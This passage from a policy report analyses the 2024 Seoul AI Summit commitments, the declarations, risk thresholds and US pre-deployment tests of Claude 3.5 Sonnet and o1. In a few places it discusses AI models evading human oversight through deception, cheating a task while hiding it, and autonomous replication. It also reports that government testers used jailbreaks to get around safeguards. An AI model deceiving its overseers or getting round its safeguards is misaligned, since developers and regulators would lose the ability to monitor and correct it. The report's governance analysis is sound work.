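Seoul added the published framework, with its thresholds and the promise to stop. This idea came more from companies than from the US government. METR dates the first such policies to September 2023, and OpenAI's Anna Makanju compared the commitments to the Preparedness Framework the company had adopted that year. Britain and South Korea combined a White House list with a practice leading American developers had already begun, and persuaded companies from five other countries to accept both.

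### Whether the United States endorsed the pledges

The Biden administration does not appear to have directly stated its support for the company commitments at the summit or in the two months after it. The announcement, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), includes comments from Rishi Sunak, Michelle Donelan, the South Korean science minister Lee Jong Ho, and somebody connected with each of the nine American signatories, but none from an American official. It lists the "US Voluntary Commitments" among the earlier promises that the new ones build on.

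The U.S. Department of Commerce release on Gina Raimondo's announcement the same day mentions the governments' Statement of Intent but not the companies' pledges, although the announcement was an obvious place to welcome them.

The closest the United States came to endorsing the commitments was a clause in the Seoul Declaration, which it joined. In paragraph 3, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders recognise that developers of frontier AI have a particular responsibility and "in this regard, note" the commitments. In the next paragraph they "welcome" the Statement of Intent. Diplomats are careful to use "welcome" to express approval and "note" only to acknowledge that something exists. However, the wording was a compromise among eleven signatories, so it is impossible to tell whether the United States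 wanted the weaker verb or would have accepted a stronger one. The ministers' statement of 22 May again stresses developers' responsibility and sets out a plan to identify thresholds, but does not mention the commitments.

At the CSIS event in July, Elizabeth Kelly attributed companies' acceptance of government testing to the White House and G7 commitments, not to Seoul. The Seoul commitments she spoke warmly of were those of "leaders and ministers", not of companies.

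The administration may have left the announcement to the hosts as a courtesy. It may also have seen little need to endorse a list that was largely its own, or have been wary of backing company thresholds before anyone knew what they would be. No official gave a reason. The administration is unlikely to have opposed the commitments, because the US AI Safety Institute soon recommended much the same approach.

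### The role of home governments

The companies gave a special role to their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they have their headquarters:

- Under paragraph I, a company should consider the results of tests by its home government, and by other bodies that this government thinks appropriate.
- Under paragraph II, it should seek the home government's input on thresholds, which should also align with relevant international agreements to which that government is a party.
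- Under paragraph VII, it should share with the home government, or a body appointed for the purpose, information too sensitive to publish.

The United States had by far the largest share of this work because it was home to nine of the sixteen companies. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each had two, and Canada, France and China had one each. Britain had none, because Google DeepMind is based in London but its parent company is headquartered in California. The British government had done the most to promote the pledges, but had no claim to be consulted as a home government. Its safety institute could still take part as an independent tester or at Washington's suggestion, which made its April agreement with the US institute more valuable.

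Government advice could be very useful. The company in the example above might ask the US AI Safety Institute whether a score of 30 was a sensible limit and whether its harmless task resembled the real one. Few companies can answer such questions alone, because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge about weapons secret. Kelly said her institute could draw on the defence and intelligence agencies for cyber risks, and on the departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services for biological ones. International agreements would help less. The Biological Weapons Convention, to which the United States is a party, bans such weapons but does not specify how much help from a chatbot is too much.

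The pledge to share information could also fill a gap in Biden's executive order. The order's reporting requirements applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, whereas most models on the market had been trained with up to about 10²⁵, according to Kelly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had not yet finalised its reporting rules. The Seoul commitments set no computing threshold, so companies could tell the government about their current models as well as the next generation.

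All of this depended on goodwill. Each of the three clauses includes the words "as appropriate", which let the company decide when to consult officials and what to show them. The US government had not promised to review any thresholds. If it lost interest, American companies could truthfully report that they had sought its advice where appropriate and received none.

A company's home government also has a conflict of interest, because a strict threshold might delay an American model and help a foreign competitor, while an accident could harm people in any country. The government is well placed to see the company's secrets but is not a neutral judge of how much risk the rest of the world should bear. The companies partly allowed for this by including independent evaluators and other "trusted actors", though again they did not commit to involving any particular one.

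### The administration's case for voluntary commitments

In July 2023 the Biden White House described the voluntary commitments it had secured from AI companies as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended those commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The Seoul commitments contain no similar provision.

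In the meantime, officials could turn promises into more detailed guidelines. The 2023 signatories had agreed to join a forum for developing and adopting shared standards, such as NIST's existing framework for managing AI risk or future standards on red-teaming. If the US AI Safety Institute wrote good guidelines, these companies would already have agreed in principle to use them.

In July 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute released a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which contains seven objectives and a longer list of recommended practices. Several of the practices closely resemble paragraphs II to IV of the Seoul commitments. Under the draft, a developer should decide what level of misuse risk it considers unacceptable and set a threshold for each threat. It should adjust or halt development until the risk of theft is within its thresholds, and release a model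 only after managing the risk of misuse. It should also consider leaving a margin of safety, which would help with the uncertain test scores in the earlier example. If safeguards are not sufficient, the institute wrote, it may be appropriate to "not develop the model at all".

The draft is narrower than the Seoul text in that it covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. It is also more explicit about trade-offs. Under the draft, developers should weigh a model's benefits when they set thresholds, and may adjust the thresholds if the expected benefits increase. The institute also asked for more accountability than the companies had promised. It wanted developers to regularly give information about their practices to people who are independent of the project and free to disclose failings publicly.

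The institute cited the White House commitments in a note, but its objectives and practices do not refer to Seoul. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, comments on the draft by Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, asked the institute to link its guidelines to the Seoul commitments. The comments recommended that developers of the most capable models adopt a safety framework "as specified in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments", assess how close they were to a threshold, and explain the role of outsiders. The companies had promised the last two in paragraphs II and VIII. Aligning the two documents would reduce the burden on companies and make them more likely to follow the guidelines.

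Schuett and colleagues also questioned the institute's method of deciding whether to release a model by comparing estimated risk with a risk limit. They preferred to include capability thresholds, combined with adequate mitigations. A company can measure whether a model helps volunteers plan a task, but to estimate the risk of an attack it must also guess how many people would try, how many would succeed and how much harm they would do. The Seoul commitments allow either kind of threshold. The institute later issued a second draft, still voluntary, and took comments on it until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

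Kelly argued that the institute should stay out of regulation because frontier models were "so new and so dynamic" that it had to be nimble and concentrate on research. Its guidance would need frequent revision, she said, because what was true in July might not be true six months later. She also thought companies had "a real incentive to get this right", since a serious failure could be one of the biggest obstacles to innovation. She saw the government's contribution as its security expertise and a single high standard, at a time when laboratories and nonprofits were each producing their own standards.

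Customers could put some of the pressure on developers that a regulator otherwise would. Kelly said the guidelines would help organisations that adopt AI, including the federal government as a potential buyer, know what to ask developers. Her host, Gregory Allen, imagined a bank's technology chief reading the guidelines and asking Google or Microsoft to prove it followed them, and Kelly agreed.

These are good reasons to leave the details of testing to guidelines, but weaker reasons to let companies decide whether to test at all. Congress could have required every frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it, while leaving the institute to update the recommended methods every few months. The administration wanted legislation, so it relied on voluntary pledges as much because Congress had not passed any as because of the pace of the science.

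### The objection that companies set their own limits

Fran Bennett, the interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the Guardian it was "problematic" that companies would decide for themselves which risks were dangerous and how to respond to them, according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). She wanted regulation alongside the effort to establish norms, and institutions that would set limits on behalf of the people affected rather than the companies building the models. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, told TechRepublic that he had seen no "mention of consequences" for a company that broke its commitments. In a report in Fortune (2023), the Associated Press had found the same omission in the previous year's White House commitments, some of which called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies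 accountable.

At the Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The department answered neither question, replying that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and were "a historic first".

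Supporters outside government had a better answer, and their view on the need for law was close to Bennett's. Ben Garfinkel, the director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether a company was doing enough. Once a company has published a threshold, journalists, customers and legislators can compare it with other companies' thresholds and with what the company later does. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the pledges would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

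Publicity works best when a company has plainly broken a promise, and the right to revise the framework makes this harder to show. If the company in the earlier example could not get its score below 38, it could raise the threshold from 30 to 40, explain that it now considers the original test too pessimistic, and release the model. The explanation might be sound, because early tests will sometimes be wrong, or it might be an excuse to keep up with a competitor. Either way, the company could argue that it had kept its commitments, and an outsider without access to the model would struggle to prove otherwise.

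A company would be most tempted to do this when a model was both dangerous and valuable. If it stopped, it would bear the whole loss, while its rivals could continue under their own higher thresholds. A law could impose the same limit on all of them, at least within one country. Nine of the original signatories were based in the United States, so Congress was in the best position to pass such a law.

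## The Seoul Declaration and the ministerial statement on severe risks

At Seoul, the companies promised to set their own limits, and governments described their part in AI safety in two texts. The United States joined both, and neither was legally binding. On 21 May 2024, leaders representing ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which set out general principles in nine paragraphs. The next day, 27 countries and the EU adopted the more specific Seoul Ministerial Statement, which gave examples of severe risks from frontier AI and announced a plan to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe.

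### What the leaders endorsed

A South Korean official said on 20 May that the participating countries were still discussing the wording, according to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* described the result as mainly a restatement of the Bletchley Declaration, with a few additions.

In paragraph 2 of the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders at the summit recognised safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". This suited the Biden administration because the US AI Safety Institute also argued in its strategic vision that safety supports innovation. But the leaders did not rank the goals or explain what a government should do when they conflict, so a government that thought safety rules were holding its industry back could have signed the same paragraph.

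The main addition to Bletchley is in paragraph 3, where the leaders called for "interoperability" between different countries' rules for AI, and for those rules to follow a "risk-based approach". Interoperable rules can differ but still work together. For example, an American developer might test a model under NIST's guidelines and give the same results to European officials. Under a risk-based approach, the strictest requirements apply to the most dangerous systems or uses.

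The clause was broad enough for countries with very different rules. Nam (2024) noted in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*, on the eve of the summit, that the EU had just passed a binding law that classifies AI systems by risk. The United States had an executive order and voluntary guidelines. Both could claim to be taking a risk-based approach, so Washington did not have to adopt a similar law or defend not having one. The leaders also continued to support a G7 code of conduct for AI developers, which the United States had already endorsed as a G7 member.

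In paragraph 4, the leaders supported each other's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". This wording covered the European AI Office, which had regulatory powers, as well as the US AI Safety Institute, which had none. The leaders said they would "strive to promote cooperation" between these bodies by "nurturing networks". They mentioned a single international network only in the annex, the Statement of Intent. They supported "existing and ongoing efforts" but did not promise to continue them. This mattered for the American institute because a president had created it without an act of Congress.

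In paragraph 5, the most political one, the leaders called for international cooperation on AI "to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". The same day, the US Commerce Department used a similar argument for its network of safety institutes. The next day, the ministers referred to human rights but not to democracy, probably because the signatories to their statement included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

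### External tests and criteria for judging risk

The ministers intended to "focus on actionable items", according to the preamble of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). All but the first of the six paragraphs on safety deal with frontier models or the institutes that test them.

In paragraph 1.2, the ministers recognised their role in establishing frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models. They did not specify the kind of framework, so a law, an executive order or voluntary guidelines would qualify. They also recognised an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", meaning tests by someone other than the developer, for models developed in their own countries that could pose severe risks. American companies made most frontier models, so this provision concerned the United States more than any other signatory.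 However, a government can promote tests without requiring them, and the US AI Safety Institute was already planning to ask companies for access.

The clause on evaluations also has a practical gap, because somebody has to examine a model before anyone can know whether it could pose severe risks. If only the developer does this first check and finds nothing, the government has no obvious reason to promote an external test, even if the check was poor.

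The ministers then listed criteria that an assessment of risk "may include":

- what the model can do, what it cannot do and what it tends to do;
- the safeguards in place, including how well they withstand deliberate attacks;
- foreseeable uses and misuses;
- the setting, including any larger system of which the model becomes part;
- the model's reach.

These criteria are sensible because a model's danger depends on more than its abilities. A model that can design toxic molecules is less of a risk when a few vetted chemists use it inside a drug company than when it is in a free app with ten million users. If the developer publishes the model's weights, its safeguards offer less protection because users can remove them. The ministers did not say how much each criterion should count, so two governments could apply them all to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

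In paragraph 1.5, the ministers acknowledged the importance of "constructive dialogue" with developers and reaffirmed that developers have a particular responsibility for the safety of their models. In paragraph 1.6, they planned to share good practices and evaluation data sets "as appropriate", and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. They would work through safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", which allowed countries without an institute to take part. They also wanted tests to reflect different cultures and languages. This matters for security as well as fairness, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language.

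### The two examples of severe risk

The ministers defined severe risk only by example, describing two kinds of ability that could create such a risk.

The first example of a severe risk, in paragraph 1.3, is a model's potential to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or with their means of delivery. A model that could not help design a nerve agent could therefore still pose a severe risk if it could help someone buy the ingredients or spread the agent.

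The example does not cover governments' own weapons programmes. For these, the ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 and human rights law, "in accordance with each state's obligations". The paragraph added nothing to these existing obligations.

The ministers did not explain "meaningfully", the important word in 1.3. In the earlier example of a company near its biological-weapons threshold, 10 of 100 volunteers produced a workable plan with a search engine and 45 did so with the model. Almost anyone would call that meaningful help. A rise from 10 to 13 could easily be chance. Governments would argue about a rise from 10 to 20, and they had not agreed on a baseline or a minimum increase.

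The second example, in paragraph 1.4, is a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". The ministers mentioned manipulation and deception, getting around safeguards, and "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human permission. The permission condition matters because a model that copies itself to a second server at an engineer's request is not evading oversight.

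The ministers wrote of a "propensity" here but only of a "capability" in the paragraph on weapons. With weapons, a person supplies the intention, so testers mainly need to know what the model can do. A model might evade oversight without being asked, so testers also need to know what it tends to do. They could measure capability by telling the model to hide its actions from a monitor and seeing whether it succeeds. To measure propensity, they could give it an ordinary task that is easier to finish by cheating and see whether it cheats and tries to hide it.

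The ministers were less sure about oversight, and noted the importance of gathering more empirical data on highly agentic models, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. They also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such models. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. "Necessity" is one of the strongest words in the safety part of the statement, and it was notable that 28 parties accepted it in 2024, when many people still regarded the subject as science fiction.

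### The plan to identify thresholds

The ministers returned to severe risks at the end of their statement. In paragraph W3, they planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the level of risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

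The governments' thresholds differ from the company thresholds under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The governments planned to find the point at which risks become severe, but did not say what should happen when a model reaches it. In the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan said companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe".

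To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government calls a risk severe if it creates more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack. It estimates that 200 people a year will attempt one, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI, so the total chance is about 1 in 5,000 per year. If a new model's help raises each person's chance to 1 in 100,000, the total rises to about 1 in 500, which is over the threshold.

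Now the developer adds safeguards that stop nine out of ten of these people from getting any help. The other 20 still have the higher chance of success, and the total falls to about 1 in 2,600. With the safeguards, the risk is no longer severe, but the model is still over the government's threshold because the ministers would measure the risk without safeguards. This is a reasonable way to decide which models need close attention, but whether the company should release the model depends on how far the government trusts the safeguards.

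The result also depends heavily on the estimates. A second government that expects only 50 attempts a year would put the chance of a successful attack with the unprotected model at about 1 in 2,000, below the same threshold. The two governments would then disagree about whether the model poses a severe risk, even though they define severe risk the same way. To apply a common threshold, they would need to share their assumptions about attackers as well as the threshold figure.

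Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose a more sophisticated version of this calculation. They recommend Bayesian networks, models of linked probabilities that analysts update as new evidence arrives. They argue that thresholds should be quantitative, even when the numbers are uncertain, so that people know when an AI model is approaching a threshold. Many companies instead define thresholds by capability alone. Those thresholds are easier to test, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), published a month after the summit, warned that it was unclear whether they keep risk at an acceptable level.

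### The missing cyberattacks

The ministers' examples resemble those in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), but the order includes two dangers that the ministers left out. The table compares the two texts with the Commerce Department's summary of the US AI Safety Institute's strategic vision.

| Danger | Ministerial Statement | Executive Order 14110, section 3(k) | Strategic vision (summary) |
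|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Meaningful help for non-state actors | A much lower barrier for non-experts | No specific mention |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No specific mention | A much lower barrier for non-experts | No specific mention |
| Cyberattacks | No specific mention | Automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities | No specific mention |
| Evasion of human oversight | Getting around safeguards, deception, manipulation, replication and adaptation | Deception or obfuscation | No specific mention |

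The strategic vision, by contrast, set out how the institute would measure and reduce risks, and the summary refers to advanced models in general. The ministers' statement was more specific about evasion of oversight than the order's definition of a dangerous model, which does not mention self-replication. The order covers self-replication elsewhere, among the subjects on which companies had to report red-team results.

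The ministers' omission of cyberattacks is harder to understand. The executive order gave cyberattacks equal standing with weapons, and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, reminded the ministers in Seoul that the Bletchley Declaration was particularly concerned with disinformation, cybersecurity and biosecurity. The ministers did mention "malicious adversarial attacks", but they meant attacks on an AI model, not attacks carried out with one.

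The ministers may have found cyberattacks a more difficult subject. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, so governments can easily agree that no private group should have them. But many governments conduct their own cyber operations, and a model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the engineer who has to fix them. These explanations are guesses. The omission also did not rule out cyberattacks as a severe risk. The ministers said severe risks "could" come from the dangers they described, which leaves room for others, and they began the safety part by calling for protection against "the full spectrum of AI risks".

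Still, examples influence which risks governments work on first, and AI-enabled cyberattacks soon became an urgent one. In November 2025, as Jackson and colleagues recount, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical operations in a spying campaign. In 2026 the US government adopted another executive order, with cybersecurity provisions intended to expand voluntary oversight of advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service. The ministers' examples from Seoul offer little support for such a policy.

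### How strong the words were

The British government announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". In the statement itself, the ministers "plan to collaborate" to identify thresholds, with an "ambition" of developing "proposals" for "consideration", so a signatory could do all of this without ever settling on a threshold.

The British wording uses "agreeing", which is stronger than the statement's "plan", and adds the word "shared", which does not appear in paragraph W3. Governments working together presumably hoped for a common result, but they could also have compared their methods and then each set their own threshold. The British release is more accurate further down, where it describes countries as having "set the ambition of developing proposals".

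The British government also wrote that countries had "committed to working with companies to implement appropriate safeguards" against models that evade oversight. The ministers had acknowledged that it was necessary to prevent misuse and misalignment, and had mentioned work with developers as one means. They used the word "committed" four times, but only in the parts on innovation and inclusivity, where they committed, for instance, to giving small companies and researchers better access to AI resources and to promoting AI education. These promises are easy to make because they do not restrict anyone. On safety, the ministers instead used the verbs "recognise", "note", "affirm", "plan" and "aim".

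Journalists made the pledge sound even firmer. MLex used "commit" in its headline, *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), and Computer Weekly reported that 27 nations and the EU were "to set red lines on AI risk". A red line is normally a limit nobody may cross, but the ministers had not said that anyone would have to stop at a threshold. Computer Weekly did add that the statement "lacked specificity".

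In its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the State Department's treaty office advises negotiators who do not want to create legal obligations to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake", and to use phrases such as "intend to" instead. The office also prefers to avoid "will", because it can cause confusion. US officials told the UN's International Law Commission, in *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice*, that the United States does not call a non-binding text an "agreement".

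Both Seoul texts largely follow this advice. Neither contains "shall" or "agree". The clearest exception is the Declaration's firmest promise, in paragraph 7, where the leaders write that they "will actively include" a wide range of participants in discussions of AI governance.

A non-binding document can still "carry significant moral or political weight", according to the treaty office's guidance. Such documents are also quick to produce, because the president can approve them without Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, a law that Congress amended in 2022 requires the State Department to send lawmakers the text of non-binding documents likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy. The requirement applies only after the government has concluded the documents.

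The drawback is that a president can drop such a position as easily as another president adopted it. The United States could have acted consistently with both Seoul texts without doing any of the following:

- passing a law on frontier AI, or keeping Executive Order 14110 in force;
- requiring a company to test a model, report the results or delay a release;
- adopting a threshold by the French summit or at any later date;
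- taking action when a model crossed a threshold;
- paying for the US AI Safety Institute, or giving another country information about an American model.

The signatories also did not create a body to check their progress or require anyone to report on it. Signing did not make a government a member of anything, so a government that lost interest would not need to withdraw.

### Eleven signatories and twenty-eight

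The two texts have different signatories because the hosts invited different groups to the two days. They invited the G7 countries, Singapore, Australia, the EU and other international organisations to the online leaders' session. Those nine countries, co-host South Korea and the EU are the eleven parties to the Declaration. Australia signed it although it did not take part in the session.

The hosts were following the pattern of Bletchley. All 28 countries at that summit signed the Bletchley Declaration on its first day, and a smaller group of leaders agreed on an additional statement on the second, as *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) recounts. In Seoul the small group met first. The Ministerial Statement was open to a wider circle, and 17 more countries joined the original ten:

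- from Europe, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine;
- from the Middle East, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates;
- from Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda;
- from Asia and the Pacific, India, Indonesia, New Zealand and the Philippines;
- from Latin America, Chile and Mexico.

Eight countries that adopted the Ministerial Statement are not among the 20 governments that the UK government named as summit participants: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. Attendance therefore does not fully explain the statement's longer list of countries. These eight presumably approved the text from their capitals or through diplomats whom the UK list does not record.

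The ministerial statement described the dangers of AI in more detail than the Seoul Declaration, although a larger and more varied group adopted it. Agreement was likely easier because the statement left the response open and all governments oppose terrorists acquiring chemical weapons. The declaration's reference to democratic values would probably have been harder for the 28 parties to accept than any language about self-replicating software.

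China was the only government on the British list of participants that did not sign the Ministerial Statement. The British government said China's representatives in Seoul had "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety". Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also listed China as attending the ministers' sessions but not as adopting the text. An article by the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, suggests that Chinese representatives signed the statement, but both official lists contradict this.

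China could not have signed the Declaration in the same way as the others, because the hosts had not invited it to the leaders' session. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, says that China "refrained from signing" the Declaration, which overstates Beijing's choice in the matter. When reporters asked why China was not invited, a South Korean official said that the organisers had discussed invitations mainly among those who attended the previous summit at Bletchley. This does not explain how Britain had chosen participants there six months earlier. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain had left China off its list of "like-minded" participants for Bletchley's second day and declined to say why. China's science ministry said that its vice minister had attended a meeting that day anyway.

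China's failure to sign the Ministerial Statement is more puzzling, since it attended the meeting and had signed the Bletchley Declaration. It may have objected to part of the text, perhaps the role of safety institutes, whose network excluded it. It may also have had little say in the drafting. Severe AI risk does not appear to have been a taboo subject in China. Tse told the ministers that leading scientists at a recent dialogue in Beijing had reached a consensus on five red lines, including deception and autonomous replication by advanced AI, which the Ministerial Statement also gives as examples.

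China, which had the strongest AI industry after the United States, had accepted neither the examples of severe risk nor the plan to set thresholds. An American company that stopped at a threshold could still face a Chinese competitor whose government had made no comparable statement.

### Shared definitions without commitments

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave probably the best argument for such texts while in Seoul. He had asked everyone he met there what safety meant to them, and each had given a different answer, according to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024). Clark thought companies could not reach a consensus alone, and doubted it would be the right one if they did. Governments can hardly agree on a limit, let alone a law, if one is worried about biased hiring software and another about nerve gas.

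The Ministerial Statement reduced this confusion a little. At Bletchley, as Nam noted, countries had agreed to identify risks of shared concern but had not described them in detail. A South Korean official predicted "noticeable progress" at Seoul in defining the risks and how to assess them. The ministers made some of that progress by giving two examples, listing criteria and distinguishing what a model can do from what it tends to do. Officials in 27 countries could now cite the same paragraph when asking a developer about deception or biological weapons.

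*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces efforts to define intolerable AI risks to the Ministerial Statement and the company commitments made at Seoul. It compares these efforts with the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, whose supporters hold that some risks should be prohibited rather than managed. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, told Computer Weekly that it was "vital to get international agreement" on which risks are intolerable. A common vocabulary is a plausible first step, because a treaty must define what it bans.

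The statement's wording was loose enough that some papers read more into it than the ministers had written. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reads the threshold plan as a sign of "regulatory appetite" to challenge the limits that companies set for themselves. Some signatories may well have had that appetite, and the Biden administration did want legislation, but the text gives little evidence of it. The ministers planned to develop the thresholds with companies and did not mention regulation as the purpose. Similarly, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes the next step "as agreed in Seoul" as defining thresholds and agreeing on responses to them, though the ministers did not mention agreeing on responses.

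In his speech, Tse called for a fuller plan. He wanted countries to define red lines, test continuously for early signs that a model was approaching one, and prepare protocols for what to do if it crossed. Governments might then demand more safety research, extra assurances or human oversight until the developer had shown that the model was safe. The Ministerial Statement includes a plan for defining red lines and some cooperation on testing, but no protocols for responding. A company or government would therefore learn that a risk was severe but not what it had to do about it.

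The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada more broadly criticized the voluntary nature of the commitments and the lack of clear regulatory targets or "specific plans or criteria for assessing safety". The last point is slightly unfair because paragraph 1.2 does contain criteria, but they are only headings, and nobody could use them to pass or fail a model. Nearly two years later, Jackson and colleagues called governments' thresholds "vague or high-level" and noted that there was still no single accepted set of the kind the ministers had planned.

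Both arguments can be right, since a text can improve how people debate an issue without binding anyone. The critics are right that the Ministerial Statement did not limit what the United States or its companies could do. Its supporters had reason to hope that governments would add numbers and consequences later, and the ministers had at least set the February 2025 summit in France as the date by which outsiders could expect proposals.

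## How the Biden administration acted on its Seoul positions, June 2024 to January 2025

In the eight months between the Seoul summit and the end of Biden's term, his administration held the meeting that Raimondo had promised, tested two American models before their release and drafted guidance on misuse. It did not propose a threshold for severe risk, and no other government that adopted the Ministerial Statement appears to have proposed one.

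### Early access to two companies' models

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after release. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. NIST linked the tests to Biden's executive order and the White House commitments and did not mention Seoul, but the agreements gave both companies a way to keep their Seoul promise to consider their home government's test results.

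In May, Raimondo had spoken of testing all the most sophisticated models. The institute announced no similar agreement with Google, Meta or xAI while Biden was in office.

The first two models the US AI Safety Institute tested were an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The American and British institutes ran separate tests on each model and gave its developer their findings before release. This was more than they had promised in their April memorandum, which called for a joint test on a publicly accessible model.

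The institutes compared each model with several existing ones, which they called reference models. The table shows the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Task and tester | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
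| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some of these gaps are small. In the American cybersecurity test, Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best reference model solved 14. The gap was larger for o1, which solved 18, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved.

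The scores also cannot be compared across the two tests. The upgraded Claude scored 57 percent on the machine-learning task in the first test, but when it was one of the reference models for o1, the best reference score was 49 percent. On the British cybersecurity tasks, no model scored above 36 percent in the first test, but one of the same models reached 46 percent in the second. The institutes had presumably changed the tasks, the scoring or the software that lets a model use tools. They did adapt that software for o1, because the version of o1 they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. NIST warned that a version better optimised for tools might do better on many of the tests.

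Only the US institute published biology results, as the British institute chose not to release its own. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, Claude did about as well as the reference models and, in most cases, significantly worse than human experts. With access to bioinformatics software, it improved and sometimes beat the experts. In testing o1, the US institute had help from specialists at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, and from the National Security Agency on cybersecurity. Kelly had promised this kind of expertise in July.

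The most worrying finding was that testers could get around Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, and most of them worked. The British testers also used jailbreaks of their own and routinely got around the safeguards. Both institutes said this was consistent with earlier research on other systems. They did not publish a safeguards test for o1.

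Neither institute said whether a model was safe to release, and they had no agreed threshold for judging that. NIST cautioned that the safeguard results alone could not determine the model's risks, and called the findings preliminary because time and resources had been limited. The findings on Claude became public four weeks after its release, and those on o1 about two weeks after its release. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results.

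These were still real tests of unreleased models, which the US government could not promise in May. But a bad result had no consequences unless the company decided to act on it.

### The meeting in San Francisco

The network of safety institutes met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election victory. All five partners Raimondo named in May were members by then, along with Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea. The US Department of Commerce also invited AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the network. The US institute became the network's first chair, which gave Washington the leading role it had wanted.

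The members agreed on a mission statement and four areas of work: research, good testing practice, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries. They described the network as a "forum" for technical expertise. They had left the details of its governance, structure and meeting schedule to discuss in San Francisco, six months after Raimondo's announcement.

Most of the new money was for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated sexual images of children and the impersonation of real people. The Commerce Department put the total at more than $11 million:

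- $3.8 million from the US Agency for International Development;
- $1.8 million a year for four years from South Korea;
- about $1.4 million a year from Australia's national science agency;
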